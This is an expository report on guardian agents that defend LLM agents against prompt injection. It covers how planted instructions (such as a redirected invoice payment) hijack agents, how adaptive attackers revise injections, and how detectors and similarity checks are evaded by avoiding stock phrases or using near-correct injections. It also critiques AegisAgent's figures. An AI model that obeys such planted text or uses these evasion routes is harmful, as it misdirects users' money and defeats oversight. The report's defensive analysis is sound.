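# Guardian agents against prompt injection: how they detect, verify and repair, and where they fail

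## Prompt injection and the idea of a guardian agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the operator. The term dates from 2022. The attack does the most damage against agents, systems in which the model can send email, read files or move money. One proposed defence is a guardian agent, a separate component, usually a language model, that inspects what another agent reads or does and can repair or block it.

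### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

A tool-using agent runs in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model an instruction from the operator, a request from the user and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. The program runs the function and adds the result, the tool output, to the model's input. Then the model picks the next step. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the choice at step *t* as

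$$T_t = A(I_{sys}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

where *A* is the agent, *I_sys* the operator's instruction, *I_u* the user's request, *H* the record of earlier steps and *C* the outside content the agent has just fetched. The operator and the user have authority over the agent. Whoever wrote *C* does not.

The formula keeps these inputs apart, but the model receives them as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with how databases work. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and input, because it only predicts the next token (a word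 or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

The example throughout this report is a user who asks an assistant to pay a bill that a supplier has emailed. The assistant opens the invoice, which lists an amount and the supplier's account number. An attacker has added an instruction for any software that processes the invoice to pay into a different account. If the assistant obeys, the user's money goes to the attacker, even though nothing was wrong with the user's request.

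Prompt injection is indirect when the attack arrives in content the model reads on behalf of an honest user. It is direct when the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the operator's. The rest of the discussion mostly concerns indirect injection.

Prompt injection happens outside the laboratory. In EchoLeak, a 2025 case described in UT Austin course slides, one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files. In November 2025, attackers had not yet adopted the technique in significant numbers, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). Nine months later, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it.

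### The loop in general form

The agent that does the user's task is the protected agent. A full guardian loop around it has six steps, shown here with the invoice:

1. **Observe.** The guardian receives something on its way into or out of the protected agent, such as the text of the invoice.
2. **Flag.** A first test, usually a cheap one, marks what looks suspicious. An invoice has little reason to address the software reading it.
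3. **Verify.** A slower check tests the suspicion. The guardian might look up the account that received last month's payment, or re-run the agent without the suspect line and see whether the payee changes.
4. **Repair or block.** The guardian removes the line (removing, masking or rewriting suspect text is called sanitizing), corrects the payment, or stops and asks the user.
5. **Check again.** The repaired version goes through the test once more, since a second planted line may remain or the repair may have deleted the amount due.
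6. **Release.** The protected agent carries on.

Few systems have all six. AgentVisor audits each proposed tool call. If a call fails, it returns a structured explanation and the protected agent gets one chance to revise. The revised call then runs without a second audit. Ying and colleagues found that one correction was enough in the great majority of their cases, which supports the design on efficiency grounds, but an attacker who can influence the revision would still face no further check. AegisAgent, a 2025 system for wearable sensors, comes closer to the whole loop.

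A second model may succeed where the first one failed because it only has to recognise the injection. Ying and colleagues point to a gap between awareness and action, in which models can often recognise an injection when asked directly whether a text contains one, yet follow the same injection in the middle of a task. A guardian can also work from less material. AgentVisor's auditor never sees the raw outside content, only the operator's instruction, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned-up record of earlier steps.

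A guardian that reads the planted text can be hijacked by it too. For this reason, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not use language models to score its benchmark, because a very successful injection might also hijack the judge.

### Where the guardian can stand

A guardian can check user inputs to the protected agent, the agent's exchanges with its tools, or its responses. Some systems check all three. *MAS-Guard* (2026), for instance, intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and the agent's responses before they take effect. It uses separate prompts to check for injected instructions and for actions that the user's intent does not support.

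The guardian can scan the invoice before the agent reads it and remove the added line. This is the cleanest outcome, but the guardian has to judge the text in isolation, often without the information that would show it to be false. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue that well-developed attacks usually get past such filters. These attacks now resemble social engineering, with a plausible business pretext instead of a crude command, so detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie. One such attack, an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

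After the agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment, the guardian can compare the payee, amount and account with the user's request before the payment runs. AgentVisor's integrity check does this, and catches an injection that keeps the right tool but changes the recipient. The invoice is still a hard case because the user never stated an account number. The correct number comes from the same untrusted document as the false one, so the guardian needs another record to tell them apart.

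A guardian that checks the agent's drafted answer reads the message that says the bill is paid. This is too late for a payment, unless the bank can reverse it. Checking at this stage is more useful when the harm is in the answer itself, as when a line planted in an apartment listing makes an assistant recommend that apartment regardless of what the user wanted.

### Two other lines of defence

Developers can also train the model itself to resist. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes training its browser agent against an automated attacker, but still considers injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reported in 2026, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from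 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Adding training examples does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes agents that became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and warns that a large collection may be the same attack repeated many times.

A guardian can still help with the last few percent of attacks and with the many agents that run on weaker models. Operators can also add or update one without retraining anything.

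The other alternative is a fixed rule that limits what untrusted content can bring about, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. David C prefers such safeguards to trying to keep malicious text away from the model. CaMeL is a well-known, elaborate version. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a very simple one, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any outside content and cannot use others afterwards. An assistant asked to summarise email then cannot send any. This cut attack success to 7.5%. It does not help in the invoice example, because paying the bill and paying the attacker take the same tool. In 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the task were likewise enough for the attack. A component that exercises judgement could be useful in such cases.

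### Where the phrase comes from

"Guardian agent" spread as a market term. The consulting firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents" to track, oversee or contain what AI agents do. The following June, Gartner (2025) divided them into reviewers, which check AI-generated content, monitors, which track actions for later follow-up, and protectors, which adjust or block actions during operation. It forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. These forecasts are about demand and don't show that the products work. Gartner published its first market guide to the category on February 25, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The category is much wider than prompt injection and also covers accuracy and acceptable use. Only protectors match the sense used here.

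At about the same time, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented *GuardAgent*, which they call the first agent built to safeguard other agents. They distinguish a guardian agent, which plans its check and uses tools to perform it, from a language model given a careful prompt to guard agents. GuardAgent turns written rules into code and runs the code against the protected agent's proposed action. It was tested on rules such as which hospital staff may see which records, so it was not a defence against injection. More recently, *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a "history-aware guardian agent" that scores how suspicious each new message or tool call is, given everything the same agent has said before.

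### AgentDojo and the usual measures

Most studies of these defences use AgentDojo, the test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its four simulated environments are an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and stored data that the agent can read and change. The suite has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases, 144 of them in the bank. One bank task is to pay a bill from a text file, and one attacker goal there is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

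The injected text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary program code checks the environment's state to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's was. The suite has varied in size, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

Four measures recur:

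- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.
- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. AgentDojo also requires that the attack have no side effects, which some studies do not.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless inputs or actions that the guardian flags.

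ASR means little without benign utility and utility under attack, since an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. When Ying and colleagues ran a widely used detector from the company ProtectAI on AgentDojo, ASR fell to between 0% and 3.6%, depending on the attack, but benign utility fell from 85% to 40%, and utility under attack was between 10% and about 25%. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier found that a ProtectAI detector raised too many false alarms and badly reduced utility.

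Small error rates add up because agents take many steps. Some AgentDojo tasks need 18 tool calls. A guardian that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless calls, independently each time, would interrupt about 60% of 18-call tasks at least once. If every flag ended the task, that guardian would be unusable. The verify and repair steps exist largely to make a flag less disruptive than that.

### Static and adaptive attacks

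A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defence until the attack succeeds or a budget runs out. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that static tests are a poor guide to security because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack. One defence they tried, repeating the user's request after every tool output, did reasonably well against their fixed attack, but they doubted it would stop an attacker who knew about the repetition and wrote the injection accordingly.

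Adaptive attacks differ in how much they adapt to their target. The "adaptive" attack in the original AgentDojo experiments only picks the best of four prewritten texts for each case, which raised success by another 10%. OpenAI's automated attacker proposes an injection, has a simulator run the target agent on it, reads the full trace of what the agent reasoned and did, and revises the injection. It repeats this several times before committing to a final version. A guardian that stops the simpler attack may still fail against this one.

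### Why attack success rates do not compare across studies

The choice of attack text can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of defence. Ying and colleagues tried seven attack texts on AgentDojo with no defence in place. Six succeeded between 2.1% and 3.6% of the time. The seventh, which presents the attacker's task as an important message to deal with first, succeeded 45.1% of the time. The average across all seven was about 8.8%. A defence with a reported attack success rate of 5% might therefore have stopped nearly all attacks or none, depending on the attack texts in the test.

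The setting matters as well. Attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo's Slack environment reached 92%, probably because attackers there control much of what the tools return, while one travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions never succeeded. The number of tries changes the figure again. VentureBeat compared results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards the latter figure was still 57.1%. (If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some of the scenarios must be far harder to break than others.)

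Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. A low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore reflect an incompetent agent. The safest comparison is within a single study that tests the same agent with and without the guardian, on the same cases and with the same number of attempts.

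## AegisAgent: one complete loop, step by step

AegisAgent guards software that works out what a person is doing from the motion sensors in a watch or phone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it with a component for every step of the general loop, from observing the input to checking the repair, and they publish most of its thresholds. The setting differs from email and payments, but it lets the guardian compare the text with a physical measurement, which an office assistant's guardian usually can't do.

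### From a wrist sensor to a prompt

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) records acceleration and rotation many times a second. Human activity recognition (HAR) turns those readings into a label such as "walking" or "sitting". Older systems use a classifier trained on labelled recordings, while newer ones write the readings out as text and ask a language model for the label. In *HARGPT*, Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024) gave GPT-4 raw readings and asked it to reason step by step. It beat every conventional classifier they tried on two public datasets.

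HARGPT is one of the five systems AegisAgent protects. Another, LLaSA, first condenses the readings into a short description of features such as the step frequency and how much the vertical acceleration fluctuates. ContextGPT adds the room the person is in. MotionGPT translates between movement and language, and IMUGPT-2.0 generates artificial sensor data from written descriptions.

Let *x* be the readings and *g* the translator that turns them into a description *d*. The system joins *d* to its instruction *s* and any context *c*, and passes the result to a language model *f*:

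$$d = g(x), \qquad p = s \oplus d \oplus c, \qquad y = f(p)$$

Here ⊕ means joining texts end to end, *p* is the complete prompt and *y* is the predicted activity.

In the lead example, a person falls and an attacker makes the system report normal walking. If the system is supposed to call for help, nobody comes. The attacker can get there by three paths:

- On the **signal path**, the attacker alters the readings *x*, for instance by adding noise, a slow drift or a piece of an earlier recording. The translator then gives an accurate description of false readings.
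- On the **text path**, the readings are genuine but the attacker changes the description *d*, perhaps through compromised software between the sensor and the model.
- On the **prompt path**, the attacker changes the assembled prompt *p*, by adding an instruction, a different role for the model or a mislabelled example.

Wang and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly than usual. They include sensor noise, which is not an instruction, and attackers who can rewrite the whole prompt, which takes far more access than a stranger sending an email has. They also assume that the attacker knows the internals of the target model.

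Attacks cut IMUGPT-2.0's accuracy from 92% to 53% on one dataset, 88% to 48% on the second and 85% to 45% on the third. Standard text defences recovered only about five points. Small changes of wording were enough to do harm, because changing a word made the motion generator produce different and sometimes physically implausible movements.

### Cleaning the input

Suppose the attacker uses the text path. The sensor has recorded a violent jolt followed by stillness, and the attacker has swapped the description for one of steady walking. (Wang and colleagues do not trace this case themselves. The route below follows from their rules.)

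The prompt and the readings go first to the input sanitizer. An encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The sanitizer uses cosine similarity to compare this list with a harmless prompt's. The score is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the score is below 0.75, the sanitizer requests stricter cleaning. The false description would probably pass this check, since harmless prompts often describe steady walking.

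Some cleaning happens either way. For text, the sanitizer looks up each word in a blacklist and a greylist. A blacklisted word gets a trust score of 0, a greylisted word 0.4 and any other word 1. The sanitizer then removes or down-weights words with low scores. "Steady walking" contains nothing to remove.

For the readings, AegisAgent uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect, with a cut-off of 2.5. It makes several normalised versions of the signal and combines them, giving more weight to the less variable ones. This should suppress noise that an attacker has added, but it could also suppress a fall, which is brief and violent and so looks much like an artefact. Wang and colleagues expect the method to preserve legitimate movement, but they could not test this for falls because their data contain none. Falling is not among the 12 activities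 in *USC-HAD* (Zhang and Sawchuk, 2012), the six in *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) or the 18 in *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012). The sample prompts for three of the target systems don't offer "fall" as an answer either, so even a perfect repair could not have restored that label in those systems.

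### Comparing the text with the sensors

The consistency verifier is the component most likely to catch the false description. It extracts features from the cleaned readings and compares them with what the prompt says about the person and the surroundings. A mismatch score above 0.35 counts as a semantic conflict. A jolt followed by stillness should be a poor match for the steady walking the prompt describes.

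It is hard to say how badly, because Wang and colleagues do not give the rules behind the score. They describe the mismatch function only as "rule-gated" and use the same symbol for it and the text encoder. Another team could not reproduce the check from this description, even using the same value of 0.35.

The second test compares movement over time. Two recordings of the same walk may differ in speed, so a point-by-point comparison would exaggerate the difference. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses one sequence until it fits the other as well as possible, then adds up the differences that remain. The verifier converts this total, *d* (here a distance, no longer a description), into a score between 0 and 1:

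$$S = \frac{1}{1 + d/T}$$

where *T* is the length of the window. Identical sequences have *d* = 0 and score 1. With *T* = 100, a distance of 50 gives 1/1.5 = 0.67, which passes. A distance of 100 gives 1/2 = 0.50, and the verifier flags it because the limit is 0.6. In general a window passes if *d* is no more than two thirds of *T*.

Dividing by *T* keeps long windows from getting a larger distance just because they contain more points. The distance still depends on the scale of the readings, so the 0.6 limit only makes sense for signals normalised in the same way. The test also needs a second sequence to compare the readings with, which Wang and colleagues call an "auxiliary signal". They do not explain where it comes from when the only other input is a sentence.

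AegisAgent computes the distance with FastDTW, an approximate version of dynamic time warping meant to save time. Wu and Keogh (2020) report in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates* that the exact version is much faster in any realistic data-mining application. If so, switching to the exact version could make AegisAgent's check both faster and more accurate.

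A larger weakness is in the signal path, where the attacker changes *x* before the translator reads it. The description and the readings then agree but are both wrong, and the verifier can detect the attack only if other context contradicts them. Wang and colleagues scored the harm of wrong predictions from 1 to 5, and signal attacks averaged 3.55, compared with 2.70 for text attacks. Comparing the readings with the text is therefore less useful against the more harmful kind of attack.

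### Planning a repair and voting on the answer

A conflict flag sends the case to the planner. The planner also treats a prompt as suspicious if it is not similar enough to any harmless prompt in memory, though Wang and colleagues don't give a number for the threshold. It retrieves the most similar past cases, names the likely type of attack and writes an ordered list of operations. For the fall, the list might be to normalise the readings, filter the words, put the description into a standard form and then reason about the activity again. If AegisAgent has only the tampered prompt, it builds an approximate clean one from stored examples. These examples can restore the original task, but the true movement has to come from the sensor.

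The executor runs the operations one at a time, each on the result of the one before. To check the repairs, it compares the intermediate result with a harmless baseline and escalates to the robust reasoner if the similarity is below 0.85. A prompt with a similarity of 0.80 would pass the sanitizer's first test but trigger escalation here if the repair had not improved it.

The verifier's scores also trigger escalation to the reasoner directly if the semantic conflict is above 0.6 or the temporal score is below 0.6. A semantic conflict between 0.35 and 0.6 triggers a flag and a plan, but does not by itself trigger the reasoner.

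The reasoner runs a language model, Gemma-2-9B, on the case several times. Each run follows the same template: statistics of the readings, checks against prior expectations, reasoning from the evidence, and a conclusion. Each run also produces a score, and the reasoner takes the median. If five runs score 0.82, 0.79, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.15, the median is 0.79, while the mean would be 0.54. An attacker has to sway three of the five runs to make the median low. This protection is limited because every run uses the same model on the same prompt, so an injection that works once may well work every time.

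Under the veto, an objection from any single run sends the reasoner back to evaluate the case again. This makes an attack less likely to succeed by fooling most of the runs, but it also causes more false alarms. If each of five runs wrongly objected 5% of the time, independently, the reasoner would re-evaluate about 23% of harmless cases. Wang and colleagues do not say how many runs they used or how often the reasoner may start over.

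Finally, AegisAgent returns the answer and saves to memory the prompt, the plan, the corrections and the output it judged successful. It uses these records to make later plans, so it can adapt without retraining. If it judges a wrong repair successful, it saves that too, which is one way to poison a guardian's memory.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested fifteen attacks on the five target systems, using the three datasets. Two attacks alter the signal, two alter the text, eight alter the prompt, and three are classed as hybrids. Only one of the hybrids combines a signal attack with a prompt attack. The target systems produce different kinds of output, so the team used one of four language models (GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-2) to turn each output into an activity label. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

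Detection accuracy measures how well AegisAgent identifies attacked inputs. Semantic consistency is the share of defended outputs that keep the meaning of the original ones. ASR here is the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong. The table averages the published results over the four labelling models.

| Target system | Detection accuracy | Semantic consistency | ASR, no guardian | ASR, AegisAgent |
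|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMUGPT-2.0 | 81.1% | 73.5% | 61.1% | 36.7% |
| MotionGPT | 82.9% | 76.2% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| HARGPT | 84.2% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| LLaSA | 86.8% | 75.6% | 61.1% | 30.5% |
| ContextGPT | 89.0% | 76.6% | 61.1% | 29.7% |
| Mean | 84.8% | 75.3% | 61.1% | 32.2% |

AegisAgent lowers the mean attack success rate from 61.1% to 32.2%, so nearly a third of attacks still work. The advertised 30% reduction is this drop of about 29 percentage points. The relative reduction is larger, at 47%.

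In their experiments, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever a correct prediction turns wrong, although their threat model requires the output to match what the attacker wanted. Several of the fifteen attacks are random noise, synonyms, typing errors or long irrelevant text, with no particular goal. A typo that changes the prediction from "sitting" to "standing" counts as a success even though nobody wanted "standing". The figures therefore mix resistance to attackers with ordinary robustness to messy input, and they can't be compared with ASRs from AgentDojo.

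The table also suggests that repair is harder than detection. If AegisAgent misses about 15% of attacks, those misses can explain only about half of the 32% that succeed. It must have flagged the rest but failed to repair them, assuming both rates describe roughly the same inputs.

*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap in a related experiment. The experiment paired sensor readings with false activity labels and asked language models whether each label fitted and, if not, which one would. Without examples, GPT-3.5 flagged 83–97% of the false labels across datasets, but supplied the right replacement for only 13–28% of those. One example of each activity raised the share correctly replaced to 93–100%. The detection figures are weak evidence, since every label in the test was false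 and a model that rejected every label would have scored 100%. The repair figures don't have this problem, and suggest that a few trustworthy examples may help more than elaborate reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also removed AegisAgent's main defences one at a time. Detection accuracy fell to between 53% and 57% without the sanitizer, 46% to 49% without the consistency verifier, and 7% to 8% without the robust reasoner.

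### Figures that do not fit together

The ablation results are hard to reconcile with the design. The reasoner normally runs only after the sanitizer or verifier has flagged something, and both can still raise flags without it, so removing it should hurt the final answers much more than detection. The team may have counted an attack as detected only if the final output was correct, but they do not define the measure that way.

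The timing results list the reasoner as active 20% of the time, yet removing it lowers detection accuracy by 77 points. These results can both be true if the 20% describes mostly harmless traffic and nearly every attack triggers the reasoner. In that case, attacked inputs take longer than the reported average.

That average is 78.6 milliseconds per query, including 8.4 for the reasoner. If the reasoner runs on a fifth of queries, each run takes about 42 milliseconds. Gemma-2-9B occupies about 18 GB at 16-bit precision, and the team's graphics card (an RTX 3090) needs roughly 20 milliseconds to read that much memory, which it has to do for every token. One card can therefore generate about two tokens in 42 milliseconds. Compressing the model or splitting it across cards would allow more, but hardly enough for several written chains of reasoning, so the published figure probably leaves out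 most of the model's generation time. Mithsara and colleagues measured 12 to 25 seconds per answer for GPT-4 on a similar task, including network time.

The comparison with other defences has the most serious problems. Wang and colleagues present these figures as averages over all target systems:

| Defence | Detection accuracy | Recovery rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 44.1% | 7.9% | 74.3% |
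| Classical sensor defence | 58.7% | 15.8% | 66.1% |
| Multimodal, detection only | 64.9% | 21.7% | 60.4% |
| AegisAgent | 93.0% | 56.3% | 27.2% |

AegisAgent's 93.0% and 27.2% match its single best result in the main experiment, for ContextGPT with GPT-4o as the labelling model, not its averages, which are 84.8% and 32.2%. The recovery rate comes from the same result, since reducing the attack success rate from 62.2% to 27.2% removes 56.3% of successful attacks.

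Two of the three rival defences in the table leave ASRs of 66.1% and 74.3%, although no undefended system in the main experiment exceeds 63.5%. Both rivals also have positive recovery rates, which should mean that they reduced the ASR rather than raised it. If their recovery rates use the same calculation as AegisAgent's, the undefended ASR behind them must have been between 77% and 81%, so the rivals may have faced a harder test. With the true means, AegisAgent would still lead by a wide margin, but that lead means little unless all four defences faced the same attacks on the same systems.

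The undefended results in the main experiment also look odd. With GPT-4o as the labelling model, the ASR is 62.2% for all five target systems, and the other three labelling models each have a single rate repeated across the systems too. Systems that process sensor data so differently would not normally fail at identical rates. Perhaps the team measured the undefended rate once, or averaged it over the systems and copied the average into each row. Either way, the table cannot show how much AegisAgent helped any particular system.

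Wang and colleagues also describe the text encoder inconsistently, a smaller problem that affects anyone who wants to rebuild the system. They name it as part of Gemma-2-9B in one place, as a Sentence-BERT-style model in another and as MiniLM in the timing results. Different encoders give different similarities for the same pair of texts, so a threshold of 0.75 or 0.85 is of little use without knowing which encoder it was used with.

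### No harmless traffic and no adaptive attacker

Wang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate in the paper or its appendix. Nor do they report how accurate the target systems are with AegisAgent switched on and no attack present. The omission is common. *MPIDetector* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks typically list injections without harmless queries, which makes false positives impossible to measure. Its own evaluation includes more than a thousand harmless images for this reason.

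The missing false-alarm rate matters a lot for a wearable device. The UCI smartphone dataset cuts the signal into 2.56-second windows that overlap by half, so a new one starts every 1.28 seconds. At that rate, a device running all day would produce 67,500 windows. If a guardian wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would start 675 unnecessary repairs a day, and each could replace a correct description with a wrong one.

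The study doesn't test an adaptive attack either, only the fifteen fixed ones. Assuming that the attacker knows everything about the target model does not fill this gap, because the attacker in the experiments knows nothing about the guardian.

### From motion sensors to agents with tools

The most useful idea to carry over is comparing untrusted text with a record from a separate source. In the invoice example, the supplier's account number in last month's payment records can take the place of the sensor. If the invoice names a different account, a guardian has a reason to stop even if it doesn't recognise any suspicious language.

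This works only if the attacker cannot change both records. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that read a screen both as an image and as structured text, and found that the same injection succeeded more often when it appeared in both than when it appeared twice in one. A guardian that treated agreement between the two as a sign of honesty would have trusted the more successful attack. Likewise, an invoice and a "confirmation" email from the same attacker will agree.

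Repair transfers less well to agents with tools. A wearable system chooses from 6 to 18 activities, and the readings usually contain enough information to pick the right one. An agent with tools can send any text to any address, and there may be no record of what it should have done. If the user has paid this supplier before, the guardian can recover the invoice's correct account number. For a new supplier, it can detect that the number is unconfirmed but has nothing to replace it with. The guardian also has to finish voting before the payment goes out, whereas AegisAgent can backtrack freely because a wrong label has no effect until someone acts on it.

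The similarity checks are the least promising part. Prompts for activity recognition follow a few templates, so an unusual one stands out. Emails and web pages vary so much that harmless ones will often look unusual, and a careful attacker can make a harmful one look ordinary. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested injections whose goal is an almost correct answer, such as an event announcement with the start time moved by an hour. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of ordinary injections within three attempts but 36.7% of these. All seven models in the study were more vulnerable to the near-correct kind, both in language tasks and in agent tasks drawn partly from AgentDojo. The study tested models, not guardians, but a guardian that measures distance from normal text would face the same difficulty, because an invoice with one false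 account number is almost identical to the genuine one.

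## Flagging suspicious input

AegisAgent compares a prompt with harmless prompts in its memory. Detectors for agents with tools mostly look for signs of an injection instead. Some read only the outside text, while others also read the user's request, or the protected agent's reasoning and actions.

### From text to alarm

A detector usually receives one tool output at a time, such as the text of the supplier's invoice, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the guardian raises an alarm.

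Many small detectors can read only 512 tokens at once, so the software splits longer documents into windows and flags the whole document if any window scores too high. A detector can miss an injection when the window also contains other text. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven detectors on commercial contracts. An early detector from ProtectAI flagged three of four blunt injections when it read them on their own, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three.

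Raising a detector's threshold for flagging input reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes setting this threshold from the easier task of ranking attacks above harmless text. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

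A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss almost every attack when it is set to flag few harmless inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured an AUROC of 0.83 for PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, on tool outputs from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injected outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. Some harmless outputs score as high as nearly all the injected ones, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through most attacks.

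An operator also has to choose the threshold in advance. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 harmless queries, aiming for at most 1% false positives. That allows at most one false positive in the sample, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

### Small trained classifiers

The detectors that need the least compute are small language models fine-tuned on texts labelled as harmless or injected. The fifteen that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. One of them, Qualifire's Sentinel, is fast enough for an operator to scan everything, taking about 0.02 seconds per text according to Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*.

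These classifiers respond more to wording than to what an instruction would do. Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied the two separately. Adding a well-known attack phrase raised the average scores of eight of the eleven detectors by 0.46 to 0.90, and the other three already gave nearly every sentence the maximum score. Whether the sentence asked for anything harmful mattered much less. Wolf Defender did best on this measure, flagging harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than a harmless one in the same style, while five detectors did slightly worse than chance. An attacker who avoids the stock phrases therefore has a good chance of getting past most of these detectors.

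Two labels may also be too few, since plenty of harmless content contains instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses three: an instruction that conflicts with the legitimate task, an instruction that fits it, and no instruction. Its classifier analyzes a model's attention patterns instead of the text. In its developers' tests, it missed almost no attacks and raised almost no false alarms. A two-label version also beat the rival detectors, so the attention patterns account for part of the improvement.

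A related method is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). Published probes reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, partly because researchers usually take the harmless examples from the same attacked conversation, before or after the injection arrives. A probe can then score well by learning when injections tend to appear. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position within it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 alone.

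### Judges that know the task

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with a written prompt and no special training. It can also read the user's request, which helps when an instruction is suspicious only in context. An instruction to transfer money is normal in an invoice but odd in a restaurant review.

*PromptArmor* (2025) has an off-the-shelf model read each piece of outside text before the agent does, decide whether it contains an injection and identify the part to remove. The tool-result check in *MAS-Guard* receives the latest user message as background and determines whether the returned text works as a live instruction to the assistant. Its prompt specifies that sensitive data alone doesn't make a result an injection.

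A judge that answers in words can still produce a score. Liu asked two models for a one-word answer and read off the probabilities they gave to each word before choosing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

This gives the operator a threshold to adjust, as with a classifier.

PromptArmor did badly when rivals tested it against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B as both agent and judge. Against fixed attacks, PromptArmor cut the attack success rate from 46.8% to 25.9%. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the injection based on the result of the previous attempt, PromptArmor cut the rate only from 72.3% to 65.9%. A stronger judge might have done better.

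### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool outputs

People often choose a detector by its benchmark score. In a 2025 comparison, for example, Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, based on the email and table tasks of the BIPIA benchmark. Liu tested whether such scores predict what a detector does inside an agent.

AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and collected 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks, all known to be harmless. Liu then planted AgentDojo's stock attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text doesn't work because AgentDojo changes its line breaks. The same method gave 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Liu put the τ-bench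 attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors and both judges. False alarms and blocked tasks are measured at the default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The detection columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test.

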